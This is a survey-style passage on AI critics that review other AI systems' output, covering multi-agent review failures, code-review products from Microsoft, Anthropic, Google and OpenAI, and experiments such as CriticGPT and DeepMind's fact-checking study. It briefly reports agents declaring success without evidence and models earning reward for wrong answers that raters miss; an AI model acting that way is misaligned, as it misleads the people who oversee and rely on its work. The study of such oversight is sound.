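One reviewer found an arithmetic mistake in a proof and wrote that balancing p with ½ − ⅛p gives 4/9, not 5/8. The correction is right, but the equation belonged to the rejected proof. The library stored the sentence as a standalone result, without recording that it came from a refutation. Something similar could happen with the heat-pump report. A critic might write that if the producer means the older model, the limit is −15 °C, and the system's memory might keep only "the limit is −15 °C".

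Later attempts did receive these lemmas. Of the library's 1,469 answers to provers' queries, 174 (11.8%) cited at least one lemma taken from a critique. Nearly all of those 174 went to the run that used GPT as the prover. None of that run's own attempts had reached the reviewers, so the lemmas came from critiques of other runs' work. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the lemmas misled the provers, which would require repeating the attempts without the lemmas and comparing the results.

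### Producers that give in to wrong messages

A producer can drop a right answer after a mistaken objection or keep a wrong answer despite a valid one. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case of the first kind, in which criticism from other agents led a group to abandon a correct minority view.

In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both mistakes. Three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, first answered each question independently. Each copy then reconsidered its answer after receiving a message from one of the others. The researchers focused on pairs where one copy was right and the other wrong. As a control, they let each copy reconsider without any message.

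The researchers instructed the model to change its answer only if it found a concrete error or better-supported evidence, and not merely because a message was present. In a second version, called structured verification, the model had to check each claim in the message against the problem, check its own reasoning the same way, and base its answer on the claims that passed. The table gives the results for medical questions, each based on 116 cases.

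| What the model received | Wrong answers corrected when the other copy was right | Right answers kept when the other copy was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 7% | 98% |
| The other copy's answer | 39% | 80% |
| Its answer and full reasoning | 80% | 42% |
| The same, with structured verification | 57% | 67% |

With the standard instructions, the model dropped 58% of its right answers after reading a complete but wrong argument, and kept its wrong answer in 20% of cases after reading a correct argument. Full reasoning made the model more likely to change its answer, whether the argument was right or wrong, and the same was true for science and school maths questions. When both copies of the model started with wrong answers, reading the other's full reasoning led to a right answer at most 1.4% of the time.

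Structured verification made the model more cautious but not clearly better at telling right messages from wrong ones. The average of the two rates rose by 0.9 percentage points on medical questions and fell by 2.6 points on graduate-level science questions, and both changes could be due to chance.

Whether caution helps depends on how often the messages are right. In the theoretical example, 64% of a critic's objections were justified when the producer was right 80% of the time, but only 27% when it was right 95% of the time. The following figures show how often producers would be right after an objection if they responded as Qwen3-4B did to these messages.

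| Objections that are justified | Standard instructions | Structured verification | Never changing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 67% | 61% | 36% |
| 27% | 52% | 64% | 73% |

The weaker producer does better with the standard instructions, while the stronger one would perform best if it ignored this critic entirely. These figures are only a rough guide to real review loops. Qwen3-4B is far smaller than the models in current products, although Qwen3-8B behaved similarly. The messages were also complete solutions rather than critiques, and a critique that points to a specific error may be easier to check.

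### Tested and proposed repairs

Researchers have tested fixes for some of these failures by changing the system and rerunning it. They proposed other fixes after reading transcripts but have not tested them.

| Failure | Repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The critic believes the producer's wrong explanation | Hide the explanation but show the evidence | Tested in LOCI; accuracy was higher |
| Agents settle on a wrong answer together | Let them search for documents | Tested by Pitre and colleagues; failures fell by about half |
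| Agents settle on a wrong answer together | Add agents, roles or a hierarchy | Tested by Pitre and colleagues; no clear reduction in failures |
| The producer gives in to a wrong message | Structured verification | Tested by Li and colleagues; fewer right answers lost, but fewer wrong ones corrected |
| An agent declares success without evidence | Require evidence from a tool before it can finish | Proposed by Sebin and colleagues |
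| Nobody uses evidence against an error | Add an independent judge that reads it | Proposed by Wang and colleagues |
| A technical error counts as a rejection | Record a missing verdict separately and alert the operator | Proposed by Xu and colleagues |
| A critique becomes a stored fact | Keep critiques out of the library, or label them as refutations | Proposed by Xu and colleagues |

Document search had the largest effect, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining several facts. Pitre and colleagues ran the same questions through systems that differed in only one feature, so the improvement probably came from the search. Increasing the team from three agents to seven reduced reasoning errors, but the larger teams more often suppressed a correct minority answer.

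Sebin and colleagues report testing other repairs, but not the evidence requirement they recommend. Better prompts for memory problems improved performance by up to 15.6%. Structural changes, such as adding an agent that summarises progress or setting stricter rules for stopping, improved it by up to 53%. The coding critics that ran the producer's work provide the closest test of the recommendation, and they raised the share of tasks solved.

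Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent judge could have caught the error in 74% of their failed runs, more than any other control they considered. They based this on the transcripts and did not rerun the systems with a judge added. Every run in their sample had failed, so the figure also doesn't account for false alarms, where a judge objects to correct work. A judge that objected to everything would have flagged all 95 runs, and a developer would discover its false alarms only after adding it to a system that often succeeds.

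## What deployed products do with critiques and what they show users

When a critic objects to a draft, a product can fix the problem before delivery, tell the user about it, or do both. In the councillor's heat-pump report, the first option would remove the −20 °C claim, while the second would leave it in with a warning beside it. Microsoft's research assistant revises the report before delivering it. Code review tools from Anthropic and OpenAI post their objections and leave the decision to a programmer.

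### Seven levels of disclosure

| Level | What the councillor would see |
|---|---|
| Silent repair | A report without the −20 °C claim, and no mention of the objection |
| "Reviewed" label | The same report, marked "checked by a second AI" |
| Verdict | "Passed" or "disputed", for the whole report or for each claim |
| Full critique | A note that the cited page never mentions −20 °C |
| Evidence only | The relevant passage from the cited page next to the claim, with no judgement |
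| Two answers side by side | A second report by another model, which may give a different temperature |
| Critique on request | A "disputed" mark that opens the critic's note when clicked |

Products can combine these levels, and they can treat an objection differently once the producer has resolved it. Showing only unresolved objections is a reasonable compromise if the producer's fixes were correct. Those objections still apply to the answer the user is about to rely on, while resolved ones mostly add reading.

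### Reasons to show more

The best reason to show users an objection is that they may know something the critic doesn't. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied AI comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. It covers 470 discussions under comments that developers had not marked as resolved. The most common reason for rejecting a comment, found in 112 discussions, was that the developers had written the code that way on purpose. A product that changed such code without telling them would have overwritten their decisions. Similarly, a critic might object that the heat-pump report ignores gas boilers, without knowing that the council has already ruled them out.

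Silent repair also hides the damage from false alarms. In GANDR, the legal system described earlier, answers got worse with each rewrite the critic forced, and someone who read only the last version could not have known this. A report that went through five disputed drafts also looks as certain as one that passed immediately, so the councillor can't tell which deserves a closer look.

### Reasons to show less

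Every comment takes time to read. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 53% of developers reported AI comments that were too long or complex, 39% reported too many comments, and 16% reported duplicates. OpenAI's Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express the trade-off as a formula for the value of showing a comment:

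P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an uncaught bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. Even the critic in the theoretical example, whose objections were justified only 27% of the time, would save about four minutes per comment on average. But if acting on a style comment saves just 5 minutes, showing it saves no time even when the critic is always right.

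Asking a reviewer to write more can also make its verdicts worse. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to write an explanation and a fix. They accepted about 1% of faulty programs either way. If the producer is right 80% of the time, the share of rejections that are justified would fall from about 70% to 61%. A developer who wants a written critique might therefore do better to ask for the verdict first and the reasons separately.

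The last risk is unearned reassurance. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. A "reviewed" label is especially weak evidence, because a product that puts it on every report also puts it on the wrong ones. The label may justify more confidence in the product as a whole, but it can't help the councillor tell a good report from a bad one. The next section covers experiments with human checkers that compare some of these levels directly.

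### Microsoft's Critique and Council

Researcher is the part of Microsoft Copilot that writes reports from web pages and a company's own documents. In March 2026, Microsoft added two features to it that use a second model in different ways.

With Critique, GPT plans the research, searches for sources and writes a draft. Claude then looks for unreliable sources, gaps in coverage and claims without precise citations. According to the announcement by gauravanand, Claude revises the report itself instead of sending objections back to GPT. Microsoft describes no further check of the revised version, so a mistake that Claude introduces could reach the user. If Claude deleted the −20 °C claim, the councillor would not know that the draft had included it.

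Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks from ten fields, with GPT-5.2 grading the reports. Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the original DRACO paper, a Perplexity research tool running on Claude Opus 4.6. That lead is poor evidence of the review step's effect, because the two products also differ in their models, search tools and instructions.

Microsoft also compared Researcher with and without the review. Besides the gain of 2.58 points in factual accuracy, the reviewed reports scored 3.33 points higher for breadth and depth and 3.04 higher for presentation. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten fields. The review step raised the scores, but it also gave the system more computing and a second model. Microsoft reported no test in which GPT reviewed its own draft or worked for longer, so it is unclear whether using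 another company's model as the reviewer contributed to the gain.

Council gives the same question to GPT and Claude, and each writes a full report. A third model then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each adds. Neither writer reviews the other's report, so Council offers a second opinion rather than a critique. If GPT's report gave −20 °C and Claude's gave −15 °C, the summary could point out the conflict and the councillor could check both sources. But a mistake made by both models would appear as a point of agreement. The user also has two reports to read instead of one. The announcement gives no benchmark result for Council.

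Both features were still in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, in late summer 2026. In the spring, according to Microsoft, Critique ran automatically for customers who had enabled Anthropic's models. By September, users chose it from a menu, according to Microsoft's instructions. Users who select "Critique" know that a second model will revise the report, which amounts to a "reviewed" label, but they don't see what that model changed.

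### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic's code review tool shows its findings but doesn't change the code. When a programmer opens a pull request, several agents search it in parallel, each for a different kind of problem. A verification step then tests their findings against how the code behaves and discards those that fail. The tool removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts each one beside the line it concerns.

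Anthropic's code review tool lets users choose how much of a critique to read. A severity label separates important bugs from minor "nits" and from bugs that were there before the change. A collapsed section called "Why this was flagged" explains the problem and how the tool verified it. Customers can limit the number of nits or require the tool to cite a specific line of code for certain kinds of claim. The tool never approves or blocks a pull request. If a review crashes or runs out of time, the status shows that it failed to finish, which avoids the fault in the proof-searching system where a missing review looked like a rejection.

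Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives figures from the company's own use:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests with substantive comments, before and after | 16% and 54% |
| Changes of more than 1,000 lines with findings | 84%, averaging 7.5 findings |
| Changes of fewer than 50 lines with findings | 31%, averaging 0.5 findings |
| Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Less than 1% |

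The share of changes that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, as one would expect after adding a tool that reviews nearly all of them. This increase doesn't measure how many bugs the engineers fixed. The difference between large and small changes is also hard to interpret, because longer changes contain more bugs but also give a reviewer more chances to raise false alarms.

The last figure may understate the rate of false alarms, because it depends on how many findings engineers rated. *HalluJudge* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers gave explicit feedback on only about 5% of AI comments. At that rate, engineers would rate 50 out of 1,000 findings. If they marked nine as wrong, the published figure would be 0.9%, although 18% of the rated findings were wrong. Anthropic's engineers may respond more often than that, since the tool attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down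 buttons to each finding, but some findings that nobody marked as incorrect may have gone unread.

In October 2026 the tool was still a research preview for business customers. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average, so the verification step is worth the money only if it saves engineers a good deal of time.

### The critic inside Google's Jules

Google added a critic to Jules, its coding agent, in August 2025. *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes a loop that runs before the user sees any code. Jules writes a change, and the critic reads it along with Jules's description of it. The critic flags problems, such as code that passes its tests but would fail on other inputs, but doesn't fix them. Jules then revises the change, and the critic can review it again until it finds no more problems.

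Jules repairs the code silently and gives the user only a general assurance that it has, in Google's words, "already been internally reviewed". Korevec and colleagues don't explain what the user sees if the critic never approves the code, and they give no figures for errors caught or false alarms. The first version of the critic had no tools, so it could not run the code. Reading Jules's own description may have made the critic easier to persuade, as the Locator's explanations did in LOCI.

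Google announced in October 2026 that it would close Jules and merge it into its Antigravity coding platform, according to Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026). A handover guide by ryanvale (2026), *Jules 要收攤，Git 裡的程式碼還不夠讓 agent 接手*, gives 11 November as the date Jules became read-only and 31 December as its last day.

Other companies still filter work in this way. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a critic that scores a coding agent's in-progress work. A low score can stop the agent or make it try again, so people never see the broken attempt. A second reviewer then posts visible comments on the code that passes. This division makes sense because people have little use for objections to code the agent has already thrown away.

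### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI accepted that its code reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because Trębacz and colleagues expected programmers to stop using a tool that raised too many. They also found that the reviewer caught more critical bugs, with fewer false alarms, when it could read the whole codebase and run programs than when it was given only the changed lines.

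When OpenAI trains models to write code, it prefers automated checks that err toward raising too many false alarms, since no person has to read them. How readily a critic should object therefore depends on who receives the objection, and a critic tuned for a loop that users don't see may be a poor choice for an interface that shows them its critiques.

Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent, and 53% for those written by people. OpenAI takes this to mean that the reviewer works about as well on both. But Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so the lower rate could also mean that the reviewer misses some of the same problems Codex does. We can't tell from these rates, because they don't include the bugs the reviewer missed.

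More than 80% of the reactions to comments were positive, but this figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's figure for incorrect findings. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes. That is closer to what a customer would want to know, but they give no number or comparison group. By October 2025 the tool was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. OpenAI's later guide, *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, explains how customers can build a similar reviewer that posts comments on their own code.

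### How often developers act on AI comments

Independent studies use public projects, where researchers can trace a comment to the final code. Their results range from under 1% to over 70%, largely because they count different things. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) notes the same problem in company studies, some of which count closed comments while others count code changes or developers' reactions.

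*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 conversations in 300 projects. It counted an AI suggestion as adopted only if the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original and the change survived into the merged program. Cynthia and colleagues instead counted comments whose threads someone had marked as resolved. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to check whether later changes addressed a comment.

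| Source | What counts as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code | 52.7% | Not reported |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9%, depending on the tool | Not reported |
| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code reaches the merged program | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Later changes deal with the comment | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool | 60% |

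Most of the tools that Sun and colleagues studied ran on models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Zhong and colleagues used data up to November 2025 and still found a large gap between AI and human suggestions.

An AI suggestion can be useful even if developers don't adopt it. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 unadopted suggestions that had received a reply. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in 24.0% the developer fixed the problem in a different way. Another 16.4% of the suggestions were unnecessary or concerned something the code already handled.

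A resolved thread does not always mean that the bug was fixed. In Anthropic's product, engineers can dismiss a finding without changing the code by resolving its thread. Conversely, developers sometimes accept a comment without marking it as resolved, as they did in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read.

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an example of how such records go wrong. A reviewer points out that a program accepts −3 as a quantity when it should accept only positive numbers. A programmer reformats the line, and the review platform marks the comment as outdated even though the program behaves as before. A later change blocks negative numbers but still lets zero through. The next change fixes the problem completely, but a final change to another part of the program brings it back. In a simulation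 with artificial programs, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong in about 73% of the cases where the problem remained. This result shows why closing a comment and fixing a bug need separate measures, though the percentage is not an estimate for real projects.

Developers usually don't reply to the comments they leave unresolved. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply. Zhong and colleagues found that 85–87% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment. Some of those comments led to a change without discussion, and others may have gone unread.

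Writing style may be part of the reason. On a readability scale where higher scores mean easier text, AI comments averaged 43–44 and human comments 67–73. AI reviewers also nearly always said something was wrong and proposed a fix, while people often asked a question first. A question might work better when the critic can't know whether a choice was deliberate. For example, it could ask the councillor whether gas boilers were left out of the report on purpose.

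Ready-made fixes make developers more likely to act. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, developers accepted 75.5% of AI comments that included code they could apply directly, compared with 64.6% of other comments. But a ready-made fix is easy to accept whether it is right or wrong, so the higher rate doesn't show that developers made better decisions.

Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) found in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* that developers merged 45.2% of pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. The AI reviews may not have caused the difference. People tend to review changes they expect to use, so the pull requests that no person reviewed may already have been less likely to be merged.

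### Why programmers are unusual users

These studies are more relevant than most to whether users should see critiques, because programmers read real objections from an AI reviewer in their daily work. But programmers expect a reviewer to object, and they can often run the code to find out who is right. The councillor has no such test and may take an objection as a sign that the whole report is unreliable.

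Experience also affects which objections people reject. Cynthia and colleagues found that each project's most active contributors defended the code as deliberate in 29% of the discussions they took part in, compared with 17% for the other contributors. The less active contributors rejected comments as incorrect at least as often (19% versus 11%), so they could recognise plain mistakes. They may have been less able to recognise an objection that was reasonable in general but wrong for that project, or they may have made fewer of the design decisions themselves. A councillor reading a critique of a heat-pump report knows the council's needs but not the engineering, and could wrongly accept a technical objection that an engineer would dismiss.

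## Experiments that give human checkers an AI's critique, verdict or evidence

Records from deployed products show what programmers did with an AI's comments, but seldom whether the comments were right. Experimenters can determine this by planting errors or using answers experts already checked. In the first three studies below, people judge one AI's output with help from another, which is the closest controlled test of showing someone a critique. But unlike the councillor, the participants are paid to look for errors, and they judge one sentence, short answer or short program at a time. The later studies are less direct tests. In three, people use an AI's help to check claims, answer questions or review court filings, and in the last, experts look for an AI panel's mistakes.

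### CriticGPT

OpenAI built CriticGPT in 2024 to help the people who rated ChatGPT's answers. The company trains its models to produce answers that raters score highly, so a model can earn a reward for a wrong answer if raters miss the error. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how the company trained a model from the GPT-4 family to critique Python code.

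To judge a critique, a rater has to know where the errors are. The researchers therefore paid contractors to put bugs into code that ChatGPT had written:

1. A contractor inserted a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor tried the bug on an existing critic, which was supposed to miss it at least once in three attempts. This made the bugs harder to find.
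3. The contractor ranked three AI critiques alongside their own description of the bug.
4. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained the critic to score well on it.

Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

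For comparison, contractors also wrote their own reviews. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. The contractors wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the Python library involved, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

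The evidence is less clear for bugs that ChatGPT made itself. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but according to OpenAI's announcement, 63% is how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's.

A critic that makes more claims finds more bugs but also invents more. To control this, the researchers searched through 28 possible critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

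reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 3.0 and one with five comments scores 2.4. A length bonus of 0.1 per comment puts the short critique ahead, 3.2 to 2.9, while a bonus of 0.3 puts the long one ahead, 3.9 to 3.6. A developer can therefore make the critic more or less cautious without retraining it, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help raters most.

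The researchers also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, delete, edit or add to them. Contractors often deleted comments but added them less often. The teams' reviews were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's reviews, so people seem to have contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

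These tests measured the quality of reviews, not of decisions to accept or reject code. Every program in the two main test sets contained a known bug, so the tests couldn't show how often a false alarm would lead someone to reject correct code.

Another test came closer to measuring decisions. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called "flawless", and asked people to review the ones it criticised. Reviewers who read the critique reported a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater scored "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. The critiques may also have misled reviewers into lowering some ratings.

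Trębacz and colleagues later wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. It read short pieces of code and could not open other files, unlike the code reviewer that OpenAI has since deployed. In a test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the deployed reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of the bugs in code by Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. Programmers who rely on the reviewer may therefore need to check Codex's code more carefully than a colleague's.

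### Google DeepMind's ten conditions

CriticGPT's users saw a complete critique or none. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated an AI reviewer's work into parts to find out which ones helped people.

Their test set contained 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate by majority vote. The participants, recruited online with no fact-checking skill required, had to match their verdict.

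The AI assistant was Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training in fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 24 of 40 valid runs produced the verdict "accurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with 60% confidence.

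The assistant judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, and individual raters without help judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters. A combined system that used the raters' majority on these sentences and the assistant's verdict on the rest reached 89.3%. The 89.3% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

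The main experiment looked at those 280 difficult sentences, where people had the most to add. It had ten groups averaging 72 people, and nobody took part in more than one. One group had no help. The other nine saw different parts of the assistant's work:

- One group saw only the assistant's searches and their results.
- One saw the search results and the evidence, meaning the quotations the assistant had selected.
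- Six saw different combinations of the evidence with the assistant's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. They ranged from a verdict alone to the full output.
- One saw two opposing outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Both included evidence, reasoning and a verdict, but no confidence figure.

The researchers warned all nine groups that the assistant could be wrong.

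### Accuracy when the assistant was right and when it was wrong

The table shows the share of judgements that individual raters got right. Where the paper's text gives no figure, the table shows how the group compared with raters who had no help.

| Help shown | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear difference | No clear difference | 68.7% |
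| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Clearly worse | No clear difference |
| Two opposing outputs | No clear difference | No clear difference | 64.9% |

The 45% is our calculation from the other figures in its row and the assistant's accuracy of 60.5%.

Only search results with evidence raised overall accuracy significantly. They helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may still be useful when the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from them. In the heat-pump report, a critic might wrongly approve the −20 °C claim, but the councillor could still notice that that temperature isn't in the quoted passage.

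Adding reasoning and a verdict produced the largest gain when the assistant was right and a loss of about 16 points when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so a reader who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that this help made little difference. Also showing the confidence figure did not prevent over-reliance. Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence figure also did significantly worse when the assistant was wrong. Those who saw only the verdict did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

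Showing raters two opposing outputs caused no over-reliance, but it also didn't help them when the assistant was right. Raters may have ignored the outputs because they had about twice as much text to read as in the next longest condition. The researchers also had not trained the assistant to argue both sides. The test was a single exchange, so we can infer little from it about debates in which the sides answer each other over several rounds.

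Every kind of help made people slower. People given only search results took the most time and got no measurable benefit, which suggests that the assistant helped by picking out the relevant quotations.

### Bonuses and practice

The evidence that verdicts with reasoning cause over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with the unassisted group, so the moderately significant improvement from quotations (p = 0.023) could be partly luck. Quotations helped significantly more than the two opposing outputs or a verdict with confidence, but not significantly more than the other kinds of help.

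The researchers repeated three of the conditions, this time offering an extra hour's pay to raters who got at least 80% of their answers right. Raters with search results and evidence scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still relied too much on the assistant, and again did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The bonus did seem to help unassisted raters on the sentences the assistant got wrong, where their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%.

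In a later wave, the researchers invited back the whole pool of raters, many of whom had by then practised fact-checking. On the same 280 sentences, accuracy without help had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, so deferring to it could reduce practised raters' accuracy more.

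Practice may also explain part of the study's best result. When raters with evidence handled the difficult sentences and the assistant handled the rest, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. But the raters with evidence could have taken part in any of the earlier experiments, while the unassisted raters came from the first wave. In the later wave, when both groups came from the practised pool, accuracy was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it.

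### How accurate an assistant must be before its verdict helps

The 280 sentences were the ones on which the assistant was least reliable, and a verdict is worth more when it is right more often. If p is the share of verdicts that are right, the results above imply that showing evidence, reasoning and a verdict changes a rater's accuracy by

14.7 × p − 16.5 × (1 − p)

percentage points. At 60.5%, the gain is about 2.4 points. If the assistant were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, the gain would be 11.6 points, compared with about 7.5 points for search results and evidence alone. The two kinds of help are equal when the assistant is right about 74% of the time.

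Jain and colleagues found that some other kinds of help worked better than evidence on sentences where the assistant was more confident. But where it was most confident, the assistant alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help, so human judgement added nothing on average.

Only 64% of the objections from the theory section's example critic are justified, which is below the 74% threshold, so the quotations behind an objection might help a user more than the objection itself. The threshold comes from one task and one group of raters, so it should not be used as a general rule. Even when a critic exceeds the threshold, showing its verdict makes people worse at catching the assistant's mistakes, although it raises average accuracy.

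### Retrieved passages or another AI's opinion

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) told people that a second AI had checked the first AI's answers. They asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, such as the study's location or main finding, and about 30% were wrong.

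One group could read the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search program found most relevant to the answer. The last group saw a statement by a language model. The instructions said that a different AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but the statement came from the same model that had produced the answers, and the researchers had asked it to justify every one. It sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead.

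| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Correct judgements | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI statement | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% |

We calculated the last column from the two before it, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people who read the AI's statement caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either other group.

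They also accepted nearly all the right answers, whereas people with passages rejected about 16% of them. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, those shown the AI's statement would have had the highest overall accuracy (92%, compared with 89% for the whole article and 84% for passages), but they would still have missed most of the wrong answers. A company that measured only overall accuracy could therefore choose the display that made its users worst at finding mistakes.

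The statement is a poor model of a critic, because the researchers told the AI to defend the answer. It is more like a biased verifier that writes a convincing explanation when it approves a wrong answer. Irons and colleagues found that the statement raised people's trust in the AI that produced the answers (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the whole article and 4.3 for passages). But people did not rate the statement itself as more trustworthy than the article or the passages.

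Short passages may leave out something the checker needs. On answers that were lists or summaries, people with the whole article were the most accurate, although their lead over the passage group could be due to chance. Similarly, one quotation may be enough to check the −20 °C claim, but not to judge whether the report has summarised the costs of heat pumps fairly.

### When evidence is one click away

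Evidence can help people only if they read it, and in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, between 10% and 28% of people clicked on links to an AI's sources. Their own fact-checking experiment put two source documents inside the task window, where participants could open them beside the AI's verdict. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

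Each participant saw eight claims, and the AI was wrong on half of them. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw no explanation.

| Explanation | Used the AI's answer when it was right | Used it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
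| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance. People seem to have used the explanations partly as a substitute for reading. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those with one.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that reasoning and verdicts cause over-reliance. Warren and colleagues showed everyone a verdict, so they tested only what an explanation adds to it. Their explanations also quoted the documents, which may have made mistakes easier to notice. Everyone could open the evidence, so the experiment didn't test how many errors people would have accepted without it.

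In early trials, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, and people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. People paid more attention to the AI when the researchers instead asked them whether to use its answer or do more research.

Some participants also took statistics as a sign that the evidence was reliable; the researchers had removed the names of the sources. A wrong claim could therefore be hard to catch if the passage supporting it was full of numbers.

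### Harder questions and more expert checkers

The gap between people and models has probably widened since Google DeepMind's experiment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 420 members of the public on knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and spotting deception. GPT-5-mini, which is no longer a leading model, answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of the people. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Combining their answers by confidence raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, too little for the study to distinguish from chance.

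Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when the model was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was correct.

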